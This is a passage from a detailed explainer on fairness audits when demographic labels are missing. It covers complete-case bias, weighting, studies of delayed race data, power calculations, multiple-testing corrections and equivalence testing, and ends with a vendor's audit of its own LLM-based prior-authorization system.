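An auditor who knew that the chance of a missing label depended only on the clinic could correct the bias by weighting the labelled patients. Each one at the first clinic would count as 1 ÷ 0.64, or about 1.56 patients, and each one at the second as 1 ÷ 0.16, or 6.25 patients. The 16 errors among labelled patients at the first clinic would count as 25, and the 12 at the second as 75, for a total of 100 errors among 1,000 patients, the true rate of 10 percent.

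More data would make the unweighted audit's wrong result look more certain. Meng (2018), in *Statistical paradises and paradoxes in big data (I)*, calls this the Big Data Paradox: "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves." With the table's numbers, the 95 percent confidence interval for the disparity (group B's error rate minus group A's) runs from about −2 to +4 points, so it only just reaches the true value of −2. With a hundred times as many patients and the same pattern of missing labels, it would run from 0.7 to 1.3 points, and the auditor would confidently and wrongly conclude that the model favours group A.

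The bias in an estimated disparity is the difference between the biases in the two groups' estimated error rates, so it can be zero even when both estimates are wrong. If an audit understates both groups' error rates by 3 percentage points, the gap between them is still correct. But auditors don't know either bias, so they can't count on the two being equal.

### Why errors and gaps go together

The bias comes from a link between the model's mistakes and missing labels. A mistake is often unlikely to cause a missing label directly, because staff usually ask about race at registration, before the model has made any decision. Bartlett and colleagues give this timing as one reason the complete-case assumption can be plausible. But the same underlying cause can produce both missing labels and mistakes, as in the badly run clinic.

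*Imputation Strategies Under Clinical Presence* (Jeanselme, De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2022) describes several such causes in medicine. People with poor insurance or a long journey to the hospital go less often, so their records contain less information. Doctors may also follow guidelines based on other kinds of patients, and so not order the tests that would reveal an illness. In a large set of American intensive-care records, Black patients, women and people with public insurance had fewer laboratory tests on their first day, though the researchers note that medical differences between the patients might explain this. Group labels, as well as test results, can follow a similar pattern. In the English emergency records, they were missing more often for people who came only once.

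In *The Importance of Modeling Data Missingness in Algorithmic Fairness*, Goel, Amayuelas and colleagues (2020) use causal graphs, which are diagrams with an arrow from each cause to its effect. They add a variable for whether a person is in the data and draw arrows to it from whatever affects it. Their main example is lending, where a bank knows whether its borrowers repaid but not whether the applicants it turned down would have. Group error rates calculated from the borrowers are wrong for the full set of applicants unless the model's prediction is unrelated to being in the data among people of the same group with the same true outcome. This is the zero-covariance condition applied separately to true positive and false positive rates. It fails here because the bank's past decisions and the model's predictions both depend on the same information about the applicant, and collecting data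 on more borrowers does not fix this.

Complete-case analysis removes unlabelled people from the data, just as the bank's rejection removes applicants, so the result applies to missing labels too. Goel and colleagues also ran existing fairness methods on incomplete training data. In one income data set, a method designed to equalise false positive rates left a gap of 0.7 points on the training data and 7.3 points on the test data.

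When software decides who gets into the data, the file usually contains everything the software used, so an analyst can recover more of the truth than when people decide. People also use information that never reaches the file. For example, a judge may notice that a defendant's family has come to court, which may also be a sign of whether the defendant will reoffend. The clerk at a reception desk has the same kind of private information. An auditor can model a registration form's rule that requires the race question on some visits and not on others, but can't model a clerk's own decisions about whom to ask.

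### Experiments that delete data on purpose

Researchers can measure the bias directly by deleting some values from complete data and comparing the result with the original. Zhang and Long (2021), in *Assessing Fairness in the Presence of Missing Data*, did this for the accuracy gap, the difference between two groups in the model's average prediction error. They knew every person's group and deleted other values, such as a predictor or the true outcome, then dropped the incomplete rows, as in complete-case analysis.

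One of their data sets holds records of defendants in Broward County, Florida, and the task was to predict who would be arrested again within two years. The researchers estimated the gap between men and women from the complete cases and compared it with the gap in a separate set of defendants with nothing missing. Over 100 repeats, the estimate was off by an average of 1.2 points when they deleted values completely at random, which is ordinary sampling error. The average error was 1.5 points when the values were missing at random and 5.3 points when they were missing not at random. In that last case, the deletions depended partly on whether the defendant had been arrested again. In a second data set, on gene activity and brain volume in 649 patients from an Alzheimer's study, the type of missing data made little difference.

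Weighting helped only when the weights were accurate. With values missing at random, weights from a logistic regression reduced the average error for the defendants from 1.5 points to 1.2, but weights from another common method, a support vector machine, raised it to 46.5. With values missing not at random, the logistic weights reduced the error only slightly, from 5.3 points to 5.1, because the chance that a value was missing depended on values that the regression could not use.

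Zhang and Long also prove a two-part upper limit on the error. One part shrinks as the smaller group gains complete cases. The other measures how far the weighted complete cases differ from the whole population, and it does not shrink with more data. In one simulated case, a row's chance of being complete depended only on the person's group, at about 56 percent in one group and 44 percent in the other. The correct weight for every row was then 1, so the data needed no correction.

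Bhatti, Sandrock and Nienkemper-Swanepoel (2025), in *The influence of missing data mechanisms and simple missing data handling techniques*, tested how missing values in fields other than group membership affect the fairness of models. They deleted values in three standard data sets on credit, justice and income. The type of deletion had no significant effect on fairness, and dropping incomplete rows gave the fairest models on average. Because they assumed that everybody's group was known, their results give an auditor little evidence about how missing race labels distort a measurement.

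Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, hid group labels in an audit that compares several ways of making a model fairer and recommends one. Hiding labels changed the recommendation in 37 percent of comparisons. Rerunning the audit with every label but a different random seed, which also changed the sample, changed it in 54 percent. The recommendation was therefore unstable even with every label, and missing labels added no more instability than a rerun did. Tomar hid the labels only from the methods and used the full set to measure each group's results, so the experiment could not detect complete-case bias. That bias might have been small anyway, because in the runs with labels missing not at random, the largest group kept its labels at the full planned rate and every other group at a quarter of that rate. Whether a label was missing depended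 only on group membership, which by the formula leaves each group's error rate unbiased.

### Race labels that arrive late

To study the effects of real gaps rather than artificially deleted data, researchers need labels that were missing when an audit would have taken place but became available later. *Bias Delayed is Bias Denied?* (Gosciak, Koenecke and colleagues, 2025) uses such labels from the American Family Cohort, a collection of records from more than 1,000 primary care practices in all 50 states. Whenever a practice adds or changes something about a patient, the database stores a new dated entry and keeps the old ones, so the researchers could reconstruct what was known about a patient's race on any past date.

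The study covered 5,310,700 adults whose race was eventually on file. Race data arrived late for 73 percent of them, and the delay was at least 60 days for more than half of the patients. The researchers measured delay from the first date the practice could have supplied the information, so the time before a practice started sending race data did not count.

The patients with late labels were older than the rest (58.8 years on average against 56.0), more often White and less often Hispanic. They made almost twice as many visits a year and had more illness, with high blood pressure in 27 percent against 20 percent. In the English emergency records, the patients without an ethnicity were instead younger and less ill, so an auditor can't assume that the bias will have the same direction in every setting.

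To see how the delays would have affected an assessment, Gosciak and colleagues started with the 1,776,729 patients they could study in the first quarter of 2018. Immediately after the quarter ended, 59.06 percent had a recorded race. The researchers calculated how common six diagnoses and procedures were in each racial group among those patients. They repeated the calculation as more labels came in, until every patient had one. They kept the health data fixed at the first quarter, so any change in the results came from the labels.

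| Diagnosis or procedure | Average error in a group's rate (points) | Average error in the gap between two groups (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| High blood pressure | 1.49 | 1.05 |
| Depression | 0.93 | 0.64 |
| Depression screening | 1.02 | 0.86 |
| Electrocardiogram (heart tracing) | 3.86 | 2.06 |
| HbA1c (blood test for diabetes) | 4.78 | 1.34 |

The average error in a group's rate was 2.15 points. Almost all the early figures were too low because the sicker patients were still missing. The gaps between groups had smaller errors because part of the bias cancelled. The early assessment understated HbA1c testing by 5.56 points for Hispanic patients and 5.34 for White patients, so the gap between them moved by only 0.2 points. Less of the bias cancelled for high blood pressure, where the early figure was too low by 2.09 points for Black patients and 0.54 for Hispanic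 patients.

The bias formula can also be used to estimate how much patients with early and late labels differed. If White patients had labels at the overall rate of 59 percent, an error of 5.34 points means that HbA1c testing was about 13 points more common among White patients with late labels than among those with early ones. An auditor who had only the early labels could not have detected this difference.

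Estimates for smaller areas were less accurate. In 37 states the average error was at least as large as the national one, though in California it was only 1.20 points. In Arkansas, the early data showed almost no difference in high blood pressure between Hispanic patients and Asian and Pacific Islander patients. Three years later, when nearly all the labels were in, the gap for the same quarter was more than 5 points, and their confidence intervals did not overlap. Among individual practices, 13.39 percent of the estimates for a racial group were off by more than 10 points. Some practices have few patients from a given group, so a handful of late labels can change a rate substantially, but doctors would have to act on the figures at the practice level.

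Gosciak and colleagues measured how common diagnoses and procedures were, not how often a model was wrong, so their figures do not estimate the bias in a fairness audit of a model. They did show that patients with late labels can differ a good deal from patients with prompt ones. A model's error rate would be biased in the same way if the model did better or worse on the sicker patients who visit more often. This is plausible, but the researchers did not test it.

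The study has other limits. Its final figures exclude about 11 percent of patients because their race never appeared in the database. The dates show when information reached the database, which may be later than when the patient gave it. The data come from primary care, so the findings may not apply to hospitals. The researchers also tried inferring race from names and addresses, which improved the estimated rates for each group but did not reliably correct the gaps between them.

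An organisation that audits its models every quarter could at least rerun old audits as labels arrive. Otherwise it will keep publishing results based only on patients whose labels were recorded promptly. Gosciak and colleagues also warn that providers could take advantage of the delays, deliberately or not, to get a more favourable result.

### Why the records alone cannot settle the question

An auditor can often rule out the most harmless type of gap, in which labels are missing completely at random. In the invented audit with groups A and B, the model errs on 108 of the 1,400 labelled patients (7.7 percent) and 72 of the 600 unlabelled ones (12 percent). A difference that large would rarely arise by chance, so the labels are not missing completely at random. Hughes and colleagues recommend this kind of check, as well as comparing labelled and unlabelled people on other characteristics.

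The auditor can rule out one type but can't choose between the other two. The next table gives three accounts of who the 600 unlabelled patients are, and all three fit the records equally well.

| | All 600 are in group A | The 600 divide like labelled patients with the same result | All 600 are in group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate, group A | 10% | 8.2% | 7% |
| Error rate, group B | 8% | 9.3% | 9.5% |
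| B minus A | −2 points | +1.2 points | +2.5 points |

In the middle column, the labels are missing at random. Among the patients the model got wrong, the unlabelled ones have the same mix of groups as the labelled ones, and the same is true among those it got right. In the outer columns, the labels are missing not at random. The columns differ only in the missing labels, so the auditor would have the same 2,000 records in each case, and no statistical test can tell the columns apart.

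Bartlett and colleagues note a few exceptions but conclude that the choice generally has to rest on knowledge of how people collected the data. Jeanselme and colleagues say the same about medical records. Adding variables such as clinic, age and number of visits can make the missing-at-random assumption more believable but never proves it. Running the analysis both with and without an "Unknown" category, as Selvaraj and colleagues did, doesn't help either, because both versions calculate each racial group's error rate from the requests with a race on file.

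New information about the unlabelled people can settle the question. Suppose the auditor picks 60 of the 600 at random, asks which group they belong to, and gets an answer from everyone. All 60 will be in group A if the left-hand column is true, about 17 if the middle column is, and none if the right-hand column is. Sixty phone calls are enough to tell the three columns apart, although estimating the error rates precisely would take more. The auditor should then call all 72 patients on whom the model was wrong, because each of them affects a group's error rate far more than a patient on whom it was right.

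Follow-up can also show why labels are missing. Calling patients coded as having declined would reveal how many were never asked, and visiting the reception desk might explain why one clinic has so few labels.

Some people will not answer the follow-up either, and if they differ from those who do, the follow-up sample has the same problem as the original records. In a review of survey nonresponse, the US National Academies warn that extraordinary efforts to persuade reluctant people may even increase the bias in some estimates. A small random sample in which nearly everyone answers is therefore more useful than a large one in which half do.

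Gosciak and colleagues looked at patients whose recorded race later changed from "declined" or "unknown" to a known answer. They found only a small difference in the proportion who were White and concluded that reluctance to answer probably did not explain much of the delay. But the patients who declined every time were among the 11 percent they had excluded.

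## How missing labels reduce the power to detect a disparity

Even when the people with labels are representative of everyone else, an audit with few labels can easily miss a real disparity. The auditor can calculate the chance of missing one before starting, using the number of usable cases in each group, the expected error rates and the size of disparity they care about.

### Power and the minimum detectable disparity

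Power is the probability that a test detects a disparity of a given size if it exists, where detection means a statistically significant result (a P value of 0.05 or less). The minimum detectable disparity is the smallest true disparity that a test on a given sample would detect with a chosen power, usually 80 percent. At 80 percent power, an audit would miss a disparity of that size one time in five.

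Both depend on the standard error, which is the square-root term in the formula for the confidence interval. An observed disparity is significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. But observed disparities vary around the true one, so if the true disparity is exactly 1.96 standard errors, about half of all samples will fall short. For 80 percent of samples to reach significance, the true disparity must be another 0.84 standard errors larger, because 80 percent of a bell curve lies above a point 0.84 standard errors below its centre. Adding the two gives

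minimum detectable disparity = 2.8 × √[ pA(1 − pA)/nA + pB(1 − pB)/nB ]

In the invented audit with 800 requests from group A and 200 from group B, group A's error rate was 6 percent, and the minimum detectable disparity is about 7 points. (Group B's error rate depends on the disparity, so the auditor has to try values until the two sides of the formula match.) The actual disparity was 3 points, or about 1.4 standard errors, so the power was only 28 percent. If only one request in ten had a label, the minimum detectable disparity would be around 30 points, though the formula is rough for samples that small.

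An auditor who is still planning can turn the formula round and calculate how many cases to collect. For two groups of equal size, *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* gives

cases per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [pA(1 − pA) + pB(1 − pB)] ÷ (pA − pB)²

The first term depends on how strict the test is and how much power the auditor wants. For 90 percent power, 0.84 becomes 1.28. The second measures how much the error rates vary from sample to sample, and is largest for rates near 50 percent. The third is the square of the disparity, so halving the disparity roughly quadruples the number of cases needed.

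Suppose the auditor wants to detect an error rate of 11 percent in one group against 6 percent in the other. Selvaraj and colleagues chose the same margin, five points, as the smallest difference that matters in prior authorization. The calculation is

7.84 × (0.0564 + 0.0979) ÷ 0.0025 = 484 cases per group

*Statistical primer* uses a slightly different formula, which averages the two rates in part of the calculation and gives 487. The size of the disparity affects the required sample size much more than the choice of formula does. Detecting a difference between 9 percent and 6 percent takes about 1,205 cases per group.

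An audit planned to detect only a large disparity needs fewer cases, which gives auditors a reason to assume the disparity is large. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* describes assuming too large an effect as the most common error in comparisons of two groups. An auditor who collects 484 cases per group to detect a five-point disparity has only 43 percent power if the true disparity is three points.

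### Why more majority cases barely help

Most of the standard error comes from the smaller group, so that group largely determines the power. The table below shows this for error rates of 6 percent in group A and 11 percent in group B.

| Cases from group A | Cases from group B | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 200 | 44% |
| 800 | 200 | 56% |
| 8,000 | 200 | 61% |
| 80,000 | 200 | 62% |
| 800 | 400 | 80% |

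With 800 cases from group A and 200 from group B, adding 79,200 cases from group A raises the power by 6 percentage points, while adding 200 from group B raises it by 24.

For groups of unequal size, the number of cases the auditor needs from group B is

cases from group B = 2.8² × [pB(1 − pB) + pA(1 − pA)/r] ÷ (pA − pB)²

where r is the number of group A cases for each group B case. As r grows, the group A term disappears and the group B term stays. In this example the requirement falls from 484 cases to 307 but never any lower, however many group A cases the auditor has.

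### From all requests to usable cases

An insurer may have thousands of past requests but can use only those with a group label, and only some of those come from the smaller group:

usable cases from a group = all cases × recorded rate × group's share of labelled cases

Selvaraj and colleagues had usable race data for 920 of their 7,166 requests, or 13 percent. If a minority group made up 10 percent of those, the auditor would have 92 cases from it. The minimum detectable disparity would be about 11 points, and the power to detect a five-point disparity would be 32 percent. Even after merging all non-White patients into one larger group, Selvaraj and colleagues calculated a power of only 51 percent.

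The next table shows how many requests an insurer would need for 80 percent power to detect the same five-point disparity. It assumes that group B has the higher error rate and that staff record race equally often in both groups.

| Group B's share of requests | Group B cases needed | Labelled requests needed | All requests needed if 13% have a label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 484 | 970 | 7,400 |
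| 20% | 351 | 1,760 | 13,500 |
| 10% | 327 | 3,270 | 25,100 |
| 5% | 316 | 6,330 | 48,700 |
| 2% | 311 | 15,500 | 119,000 |

With complete labels, 3,270 requests would be enough for a group with a 10 percent share. The insurer needs 25,100, almost eight times as many, because only 13 percent of requests have a label. The real number may be higher, because staff often record race at lower rates for some groups. If 13 percent of all requests still had a label but only 8 percent of group B's did, the insurer would need about 40,000.

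Power also differs between attributes in the same data. Selvaraj and colleagues could use 6,505 requests to compare men and women, seven times as many as for race. An audit can therefore be reliable for sex but nearly useless for race, and reporting only the size of the data set would hide this.

### Rates that use only some of the cases

The figures above are for the overall error rate. Measuring the true positive rate takes more cases because it uses only people with the positive outcome, here those whose request the nurse approved. If the nurse approved half of all requests, an auditor would need twice as many requests, about 50,000 for a group with a 10 percent share, to detect that 11 percent of approved requests were needlessly escalated in one group and 6 percent in the other. If a model predicted an outcome that occurs in one patient in ten, the same comparison would take about 250,000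 patients.

Combining two attributes reduces the numbers again. Suppose an auditor wants to compare low-income members of a minority group with everyone else. If the group makes up 10 percent of requests and a fifth of its members have low incomes, the combined group makes up only 2 percent. The auditor also needs both labels for every request. Selvaraj and colleagues had usable race for 13 percent of requests and usable insurance type, their stand-in for socioeconomic status, for 27 percent. If gaps in the two fields were unrelated, only 3.5 percent of requests would have both labels, and the insurer would need about 440,000 requests. If every request with a race also had an insurance type, it would need the 119,000 in the table's last row. The true figure is probably in between, because gaps in different fields tend to occur together.

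Even large data sets can have very few people at this level. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, cite a standard data set of 48,842 people from the 1994 American census. Some combinations of race and gender in it contain fewer than 50 people, and many combinations of race and ten-year age band contain only one person.

Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, built an artificial set of health records with 12,000 patients for each of 16 diseases. They sorted the patients into 78 groups by 15 attributes, including race, income and housing, and by three combinations of attributes. In the test data, the median group had 308 patients, 54 groups had fewer than 500, and the smallest, Black patients without insurance, had 30.

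Roy and colleagues then tested for gaps in true and false positive rates. Race had a larger average gap than access to food (27 points against 19), but the race gap was significant for only 11 of the 16 diseases and the food gap for all 16. The smallest racial group had about nine patients with the disease, compared with 123 in the smaller food group. The ratio of each attribute's gap to its minimum detectable disparity predicted significance better than the gap alone, with a rank correlation of 0.78 instead of 0.56 (1 would be an exact match in ordering). This improvement is partly built in, because a significance test itself compares a gap with its standard error. But the ratio is worth printing beside a gap, because it shows whether the audit had enough cases to detect a gap of that size.

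### Groups too small for any result to be significant

If a group is too small, even the most extreme result for it would not be statistically significant. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) calls the region where this happens the "no-power zone". It calls the smallest disparity that an audit can detect for a given group size the resolution limit.

The limit is strictest when the bad outcome is common. For a system that turns down 90 percent of applicants, Ferrara and colleagues calculated a figure of 35 members, which comes from the chance of rejecting everyone in the group. If the group has the same 90 percent rejection rate as everyone else, the chance that the system rejects all 35 members is 0.9 to the power of 35, or about 2.5 percent. That is the cut-off for one direction in a two-sided test at the 5 percent level. In a smaller group, even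 rejecting everyone would not be statistically significant evidence of a disparity.

When the bad outcome is rarer, a disparity in a small group can be statistically significant, but only if the gap is very large. Ferrara and colleagues calculate that if a system turns down 40 percent of everyone, it must turn down at least 8 members of a group of 10 for the disparity to be significant. Model errors are usually rarer still. If a model errs on 6 percent of a large majority, it must make at least three errors in a group of 10 for the disparity to be significant. Two errors would not be enough, although that is an error rate of 20 percent.

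The limit also applies when the model favours the small group. Even if the model made no mistakes on a group, the group would need about 60 cases for its error rate to be significantly lower than 6 percent.

*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) uses a simulation to show how detection improves as groups grow. The simulated true positive rate was 85 percent in one very large group and 70 percent in several small ones, and the model did not know which group anyone belonged to. The researchers varied the number of people with the positive outcome in each small group and counted how often the 15-point gap was statistically significant.

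| People with the positive outcome in the small group | Groups in which the gap was significant |
|---|---|
| 5 | 9% |
| 10 | 23% |
| 30 | 52% |
| 80 | 85% |
| 120 | 95% |

These counts are planned sizes, and the number of people who entered the test was about a tenth lower. They include only people with the positive outcome, who made up half of each group, so the row for 120 describes a group of about 240. The results agree well with the power formula, which predicts power of about 10 percent for the first row and 93 percent for the last.

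In a companion experiment, 7 percent of small groups with no gap produced a significant result by chance. So with five positive cases, the test flagged a 15-point gap hardly more often than it flagged a gap where none existed. The 15-point gap is three times the margin that Selvaraj and colleagues used, and detecting smaller gaps takes far more cases.

Small groups limit power even with a better test. Ferrara and colleagues switch to a method designed for small samples whenever any of the counts falls below 30. This gives more trustworthy intervals for small groups, but they are still wide. Auditors can add information by pooling small groups with related ones, which requires further assumptions.

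### Testing many groups

An audit of several attributes involves many comparisons, and each one raises the chance of a false alarm. If a model treats everybody equally and an auditor runs ten independent tests at the 5 percent level, the chance of at least one significant result is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent.

The usual remedy is to make each test stricter. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) compares each group of patients with everyone outside it and applies the Bonferroni correction, which amounts to dividing the 5 percent cut-off by the number of tests. With ten tests, a P value must be 0.005 or less to count as significant, and the 1.96 in the power formula becomes 2.81. The auditor who needed 484 cases per group then needs about 820. With 484, the power falls from 80 to 50 percent.

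Both *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* and Roy and colleagues use a milder method, the Benjamini-Hochberg correction. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the gaps an audit flags, instead of the chance of any false alarm. The auditor ranks the P values and compares the smallest of ten with 0.005, the next with 0.01, and so on up to 0.05. This reduces power only slightly when many groups have real disparities. When only one group in ten has one, its P value usually still has to be close to 0.005.

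Either correction reduces false alarms but misses more real disparities, which suits a model's maker better than the people the model might harm. Auditors can miss fewer disparities by choosing a few comparisons in advance, but then they may leave out groups that matter. Roy and colleagues did not plan tests for their three combinations of attributes, which had the largest gaps in the study. The smallest groups in those combinations had only 30 to 45 patients, so tests might have detected little anyway.

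The problem is less obvious for attributes measured on a scale, such as age or a neighbourhood's deprivation score. An auditor could split people at every possible age and report the split with the largest gap, but that would mean running dozens of tests. *FairTree* (Debelak, 2026) avoids this by running a single test on the whole scale. It sorts the cases by age, keeps a running total of each prediction error minus the average error, and checks whether the total ever moves further from zero than chance would explain.

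### Why the largest gap looks too large

Small samples also produce apparent gaps where none exist. Suppose a model errs on 6 percent of cases in each of ten groups, and the auditor has 50 cases from each. By chance, one group might have no errors and another six. On average, the observed error rates of the best and worst groups would differ by about 10 points although the true difference is zero, so an auditor who reports only the largest gap is reporting mostly noise.

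Lum and colleagues show that this affects all the common summaries of differences across many groups, including the gap between the highest and lowest rates, their ratio and the variance. They simulated 5,000 people split evenly into 5 to 150 groups and compared each summary with its true value. Every summary was too high on average, and the error grew as the same people were split into more, smaller groups. A model could therefore seem less fair by language than by age only because the data contained more languages (40) than age bands (15).

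The variance, which measures how widely the groups' rates spread around their average, is the easiest to correct. On average,

observed variance = true variance + average sampling variance of the groups' rates

For a group of n cases with error rate p, the sampling variance is p(1 − p)/n. The auditor can estimate this for each group and subtract the average from the observed variance across groups. If the result is negative, Lum and colleagues set it to zero.

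An interval around the corrected figure needs a second correction if it comes from the bootstrap, a common method in which the analyst draws many new samples from the existing data, recalculates the figure each time and uses the spread of the results as the interval. Each new sample contains the chance variation of the original data plus more from the redrawing, so subtracting the sampling variance once is not enough. Lum and colleagues simulated 100 groups with the same true performance. The 95 percent intervals never contained the true value of zero when the variance was uncorrected or corrected once, but more than 99 percent did after both corrections. When the groups really differed, the intervals with both corrections contained the true value in 93 to 95 percent of simulations, against 10 to 15 percent for the uncorrected ones.

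They also tested the method on the census data, with a model that predicted who earned more than $50,000 a year. The uncorrected intervals indicated that the true positive rate differed between racial groups and between age groups. The corrected intervals included zero for both comparisons. The smallest racial group made up 0.9 percent of the test data and the smallest age group 0.1 percent, so chance could have produced much of the apparent difference.

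When power is low, statistically significant gaps tend to exaggerate the true disparity, even when an auditor compares only two groups. In the invented audit with 800 and 200 requests, the observed gap must be about four points or more to be significant. If the true disparity is three points, any audit that detects it will overstate it by about a third or more, so an auditor who publishes only significant gaps will publish only overstated ones.

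## What an inconclusive result means and how it differs from no disparity

An audit with few labelled cases often can't distinguish a large disparity from none. To report such a result properly, the auditor has to declare a tolerance band in advance, which is the range of disparities considered too small to matter, for example −5 to +5 points.

The auditor then compares the band with the 95 percent confidence interval for the disparity. An interval entirely outside the band shows a disparity that matters, and one entirely inside shows that any disparity is negligible. If the interval crosses an edge of the band, the result is inconclusive, because the data are compatible with both a negligible disparity and one that matters. Selvaraj and colleagues used this rule for prior authorization. In *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, Huang and Hooker (2026) propose much the same rule for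 insurance prices, with the verdicts Pass, Fail and Insufficient Information, and stress that insufficient information is not a pass.

The table applies a band of ±5 points to some invented intervals.

| 95% interval for the disparity (points) | Significantly different from zero? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| +6 to +12 | Yes | Disparity shown |
| −2 to +3 | No | Negligible |
| +1 to +4 | Yes | Negligible |
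| −1.3 to +7.3 | No | Inconclusive |
| +2 to +9 | Yes | Inconclusive |

The verdict does not depend on whether the interval contains zero. In the third row, the model almost certainly does worse on one group, but by less than the auditor cares about. In the last row, it also almost certainly does worse on one group, but the gap may or may not be large enough to matter. An auditor who reports only "inconclusive" for the last row leaves out the evidence that the model does worse on one group.

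### Why a non-significant test does not show equality

Many audits use only a significance test and treat a non-significant result as a pass. Medical researchers have long made the same mistake. *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) describes a trial that compared the drug octreotide with an injection treatment for bleeding veins. The researchers had calculated that they needed 1,800 patients but enrolled 100, which gave them a 5 percent chance of a significant result if the treatments differed by the amount they considered worthwhile. They found no significant difference and concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although their confidence interval included differences in cure rates of up to 20 percentage points.

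Several small studies can all miss the same effect. Altman and Bland also cite 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after a heart attack, of which only five were significant. Together the trials showed that the drugs cut deaths by 22 percent. The non-significant results had delayed recognition of the benefit for years. Similarly, 24 hospitals could each audit the same model on their own patients, and most could report no significant disparity even though the model consistently does worse on one group.

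Counting a non-significant result as a pass also rewards small audits, so a company that wants a clean result has a reason to collect as little data as possible. An audit with 484 cases per group has 80 percent power, as calculated earlier, to detect a gap between error rates of 11 and 6 percent, but one with 50 cases per group has only about 15 percent.

### Equivalence testing and the burden of proof

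An ordinary significance test starts by assuming that the disparity is zero, but an equivalence test starts by assuming that it is too large, and the model passes only if the data contradict that assumption. *The Abuse of Power* (Hoenig and Heisey, 2001) describes this as reversing the burden of proof. The statistician Donald Schuirmann set out the standard method in 1987 for regulators who needed evidence that two versions of a drug were equivalent.

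The method, called two one-sided tests, works as follows. Let d be the observed disparity, SE its standard error and δ the edge of the band. The auditor calculates

(d + δ) ÷ SE, to rule out a true disparity of −δ or below

(δ − d) ÷ SE, to rule out a true disparity of +δ or above

Both results must exceed 1.645, the value above which 5 percent of a standard bell curve lies. In the invented audit with 800 and 200 requests, d was 3 points and SE was about 2.2. With a band of ±5 points, the results are 3.7 and 0.9. The auditor can rule out a disparity of −5 points but not one of +5, so the model does not pass.

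With ten times as many requests and the same error rates, SE would fall to about 0.7 and the results would be 11.5 and 2.9. The model would pass, even though the three-point disparity would be highly significant in an ordinary test. More data help a model pass an equivalence test if its true disparity is inside the band, but with enough data any disparity becomes significant in an ordinary test.

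A model passes both tests exactly when its 90 percent confidence interval lies inside the band. The interval is 90 percent rather than 95 because the true disparity can't be beyond both edges at once, so a model can wrongly pass only one of the tests, and the chance of that is at most 5 percent. Selvaraj and colleagues used 95 percent intervals, which lowers that maximum to 2.5 percent but makes it harder for a good model to pass.

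A narrower band requires more data. If a model errs on 6 percent of cases in both groups, it needs about 390 cases per group for an 80 percent chance of passing with a band of ±5 points, and about 2,400 with a band of ±2 points. A true disparity near the edge of the band also requires many cases. A model with error rates of 6 and 9 percent has a disparity of three points, and needs about 2,100 cases per group for the same chance of passing with a band of ±5 points.

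An audit's verdict also depends on using the correct standard error. Huang and Hooker studied quotes from 34 car insurers in Illinois for the same driver at addresses in 923 zip codes. A pricing algorithm always gives the same quote for the same details, so the usual formula, which assumes random variation in prices, does not apply. The correct standard errors differed from the usual ones by a factor of up to 2.6, in either direction. With the correct standard errors, every insurer failed, charging $34 to $158 more a year in mostly non-White zip codes than in White ones of comparable risk. Insurers have disputed the measure of risk, and the study compares areas rather than individual drivers.

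### Anterior's audit of its own system

Selvaraj and colleagues work for Anterior, the company that makes the prior-authorization system they audited. The system uses large language models and fixed rules to check a patient's documents, which can run to hundreds of pages of notes and faxes, against the insurer's guideline for the treatment. It recommends approval or escalation to a human reviewer, never denial.

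The audit covered 7,166 requests under 27 guidelines, all handled by one version of the system. Registered nurses reviewed every request using the same documents, and the auditors counted an error whenever the system and the nurse disagreed. The system wrongly approved 230 requests and needlessly escalated 203, an error rate of 6.0 percent.

The auditors used a patient's group only if the clinical documents stated it explicitly. They compared women with men, patients aged 22 to 50 with older ones, and non-White with White patients. They used insurance type for socioeconomic status, counting Medicaid and public insurance marketplace plans as low, and commercial and employer plans as high. They left patients on Medicare out of this comparison because Medicare does not indicate income, which excluded most patients over 65.

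They set the tolerance band at ±5 points and required 80 percent power to detect a five-point disparity before concluding that there was no meaningful disparity. The table shows the unadjusted results. Each disparity is the first group's error rate minus the second's.

| Comparison | Usable cases | Error rates | 95% interval (points) | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women, men | 6,505 | 5.8%, 6.3% | −1.74 to 0.65 | 1.00 |
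| Younger, older | 6,786 | 5.8%, 6.3% | −1.69 to 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Low, high socioeconomic status | 1,929 | 5.9%, 5.7% | −2.55 to 2.83 | 0.88 |
| Non-White, White | 920 | 6.7%, 7.3% | −4.82 to 3.68 | 0.51 |

Because groups might request different treatments, the auditors also estimated each disparity with a logistic regression that adjusted for the guideline and one other characteristic, and found the interval by bootstrap. For sex, age and socioeconomic status, every adjusted interval in this main analysis stayed inside the band. For race, none did:

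- adjusted for guideline and sex, −4.72 to 5.50
- adjusted for guideline and age, −5.01 to 5.69
- adjusted for guideline and socioeconomic status, −5.79 to 4.67

All three are more than 10 points wide, so none could fit inside a 10-point band. Only 21 guidelines had both White and non-White patients, and those guidelines had 164 non-White patients in total, or about eight each. The auditors concluded that the system showed no meaningful disparity by sex, age or socioeconomic status, and that the result for race was inconclusive.

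### Which rule should decide the race result

The audit's two rules give different results for the unadjusted race comparison. The interval from −4.82 to 3.68 lies inside the band, so the disparity is negligible under the interval rule, but the power was only 0.51, which makes the result inconclusive under the power rule.

Statisticians have long objected to calculating power after the data are in. The most common version, observed power, is the power to detect a disparity of exactly the size observed. Hoenig and Heisey show that for any given test it depends only on the P value, so it adds no further information. *Addressing common inferential mistakes when failing to reject the null-hypothesis* (Schmidt, Heimel and Cui, 2025) compares two medical results that both have a P value of 0.71 and observed power of 7 percent. In one, the treatment could plausibly cut the risk by more than half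 or nearly double it. In the other, it could plausibly change the risk by at most 1 percent. Observed power makes both look underpowered, but the second is a precise finding of almost no effect.

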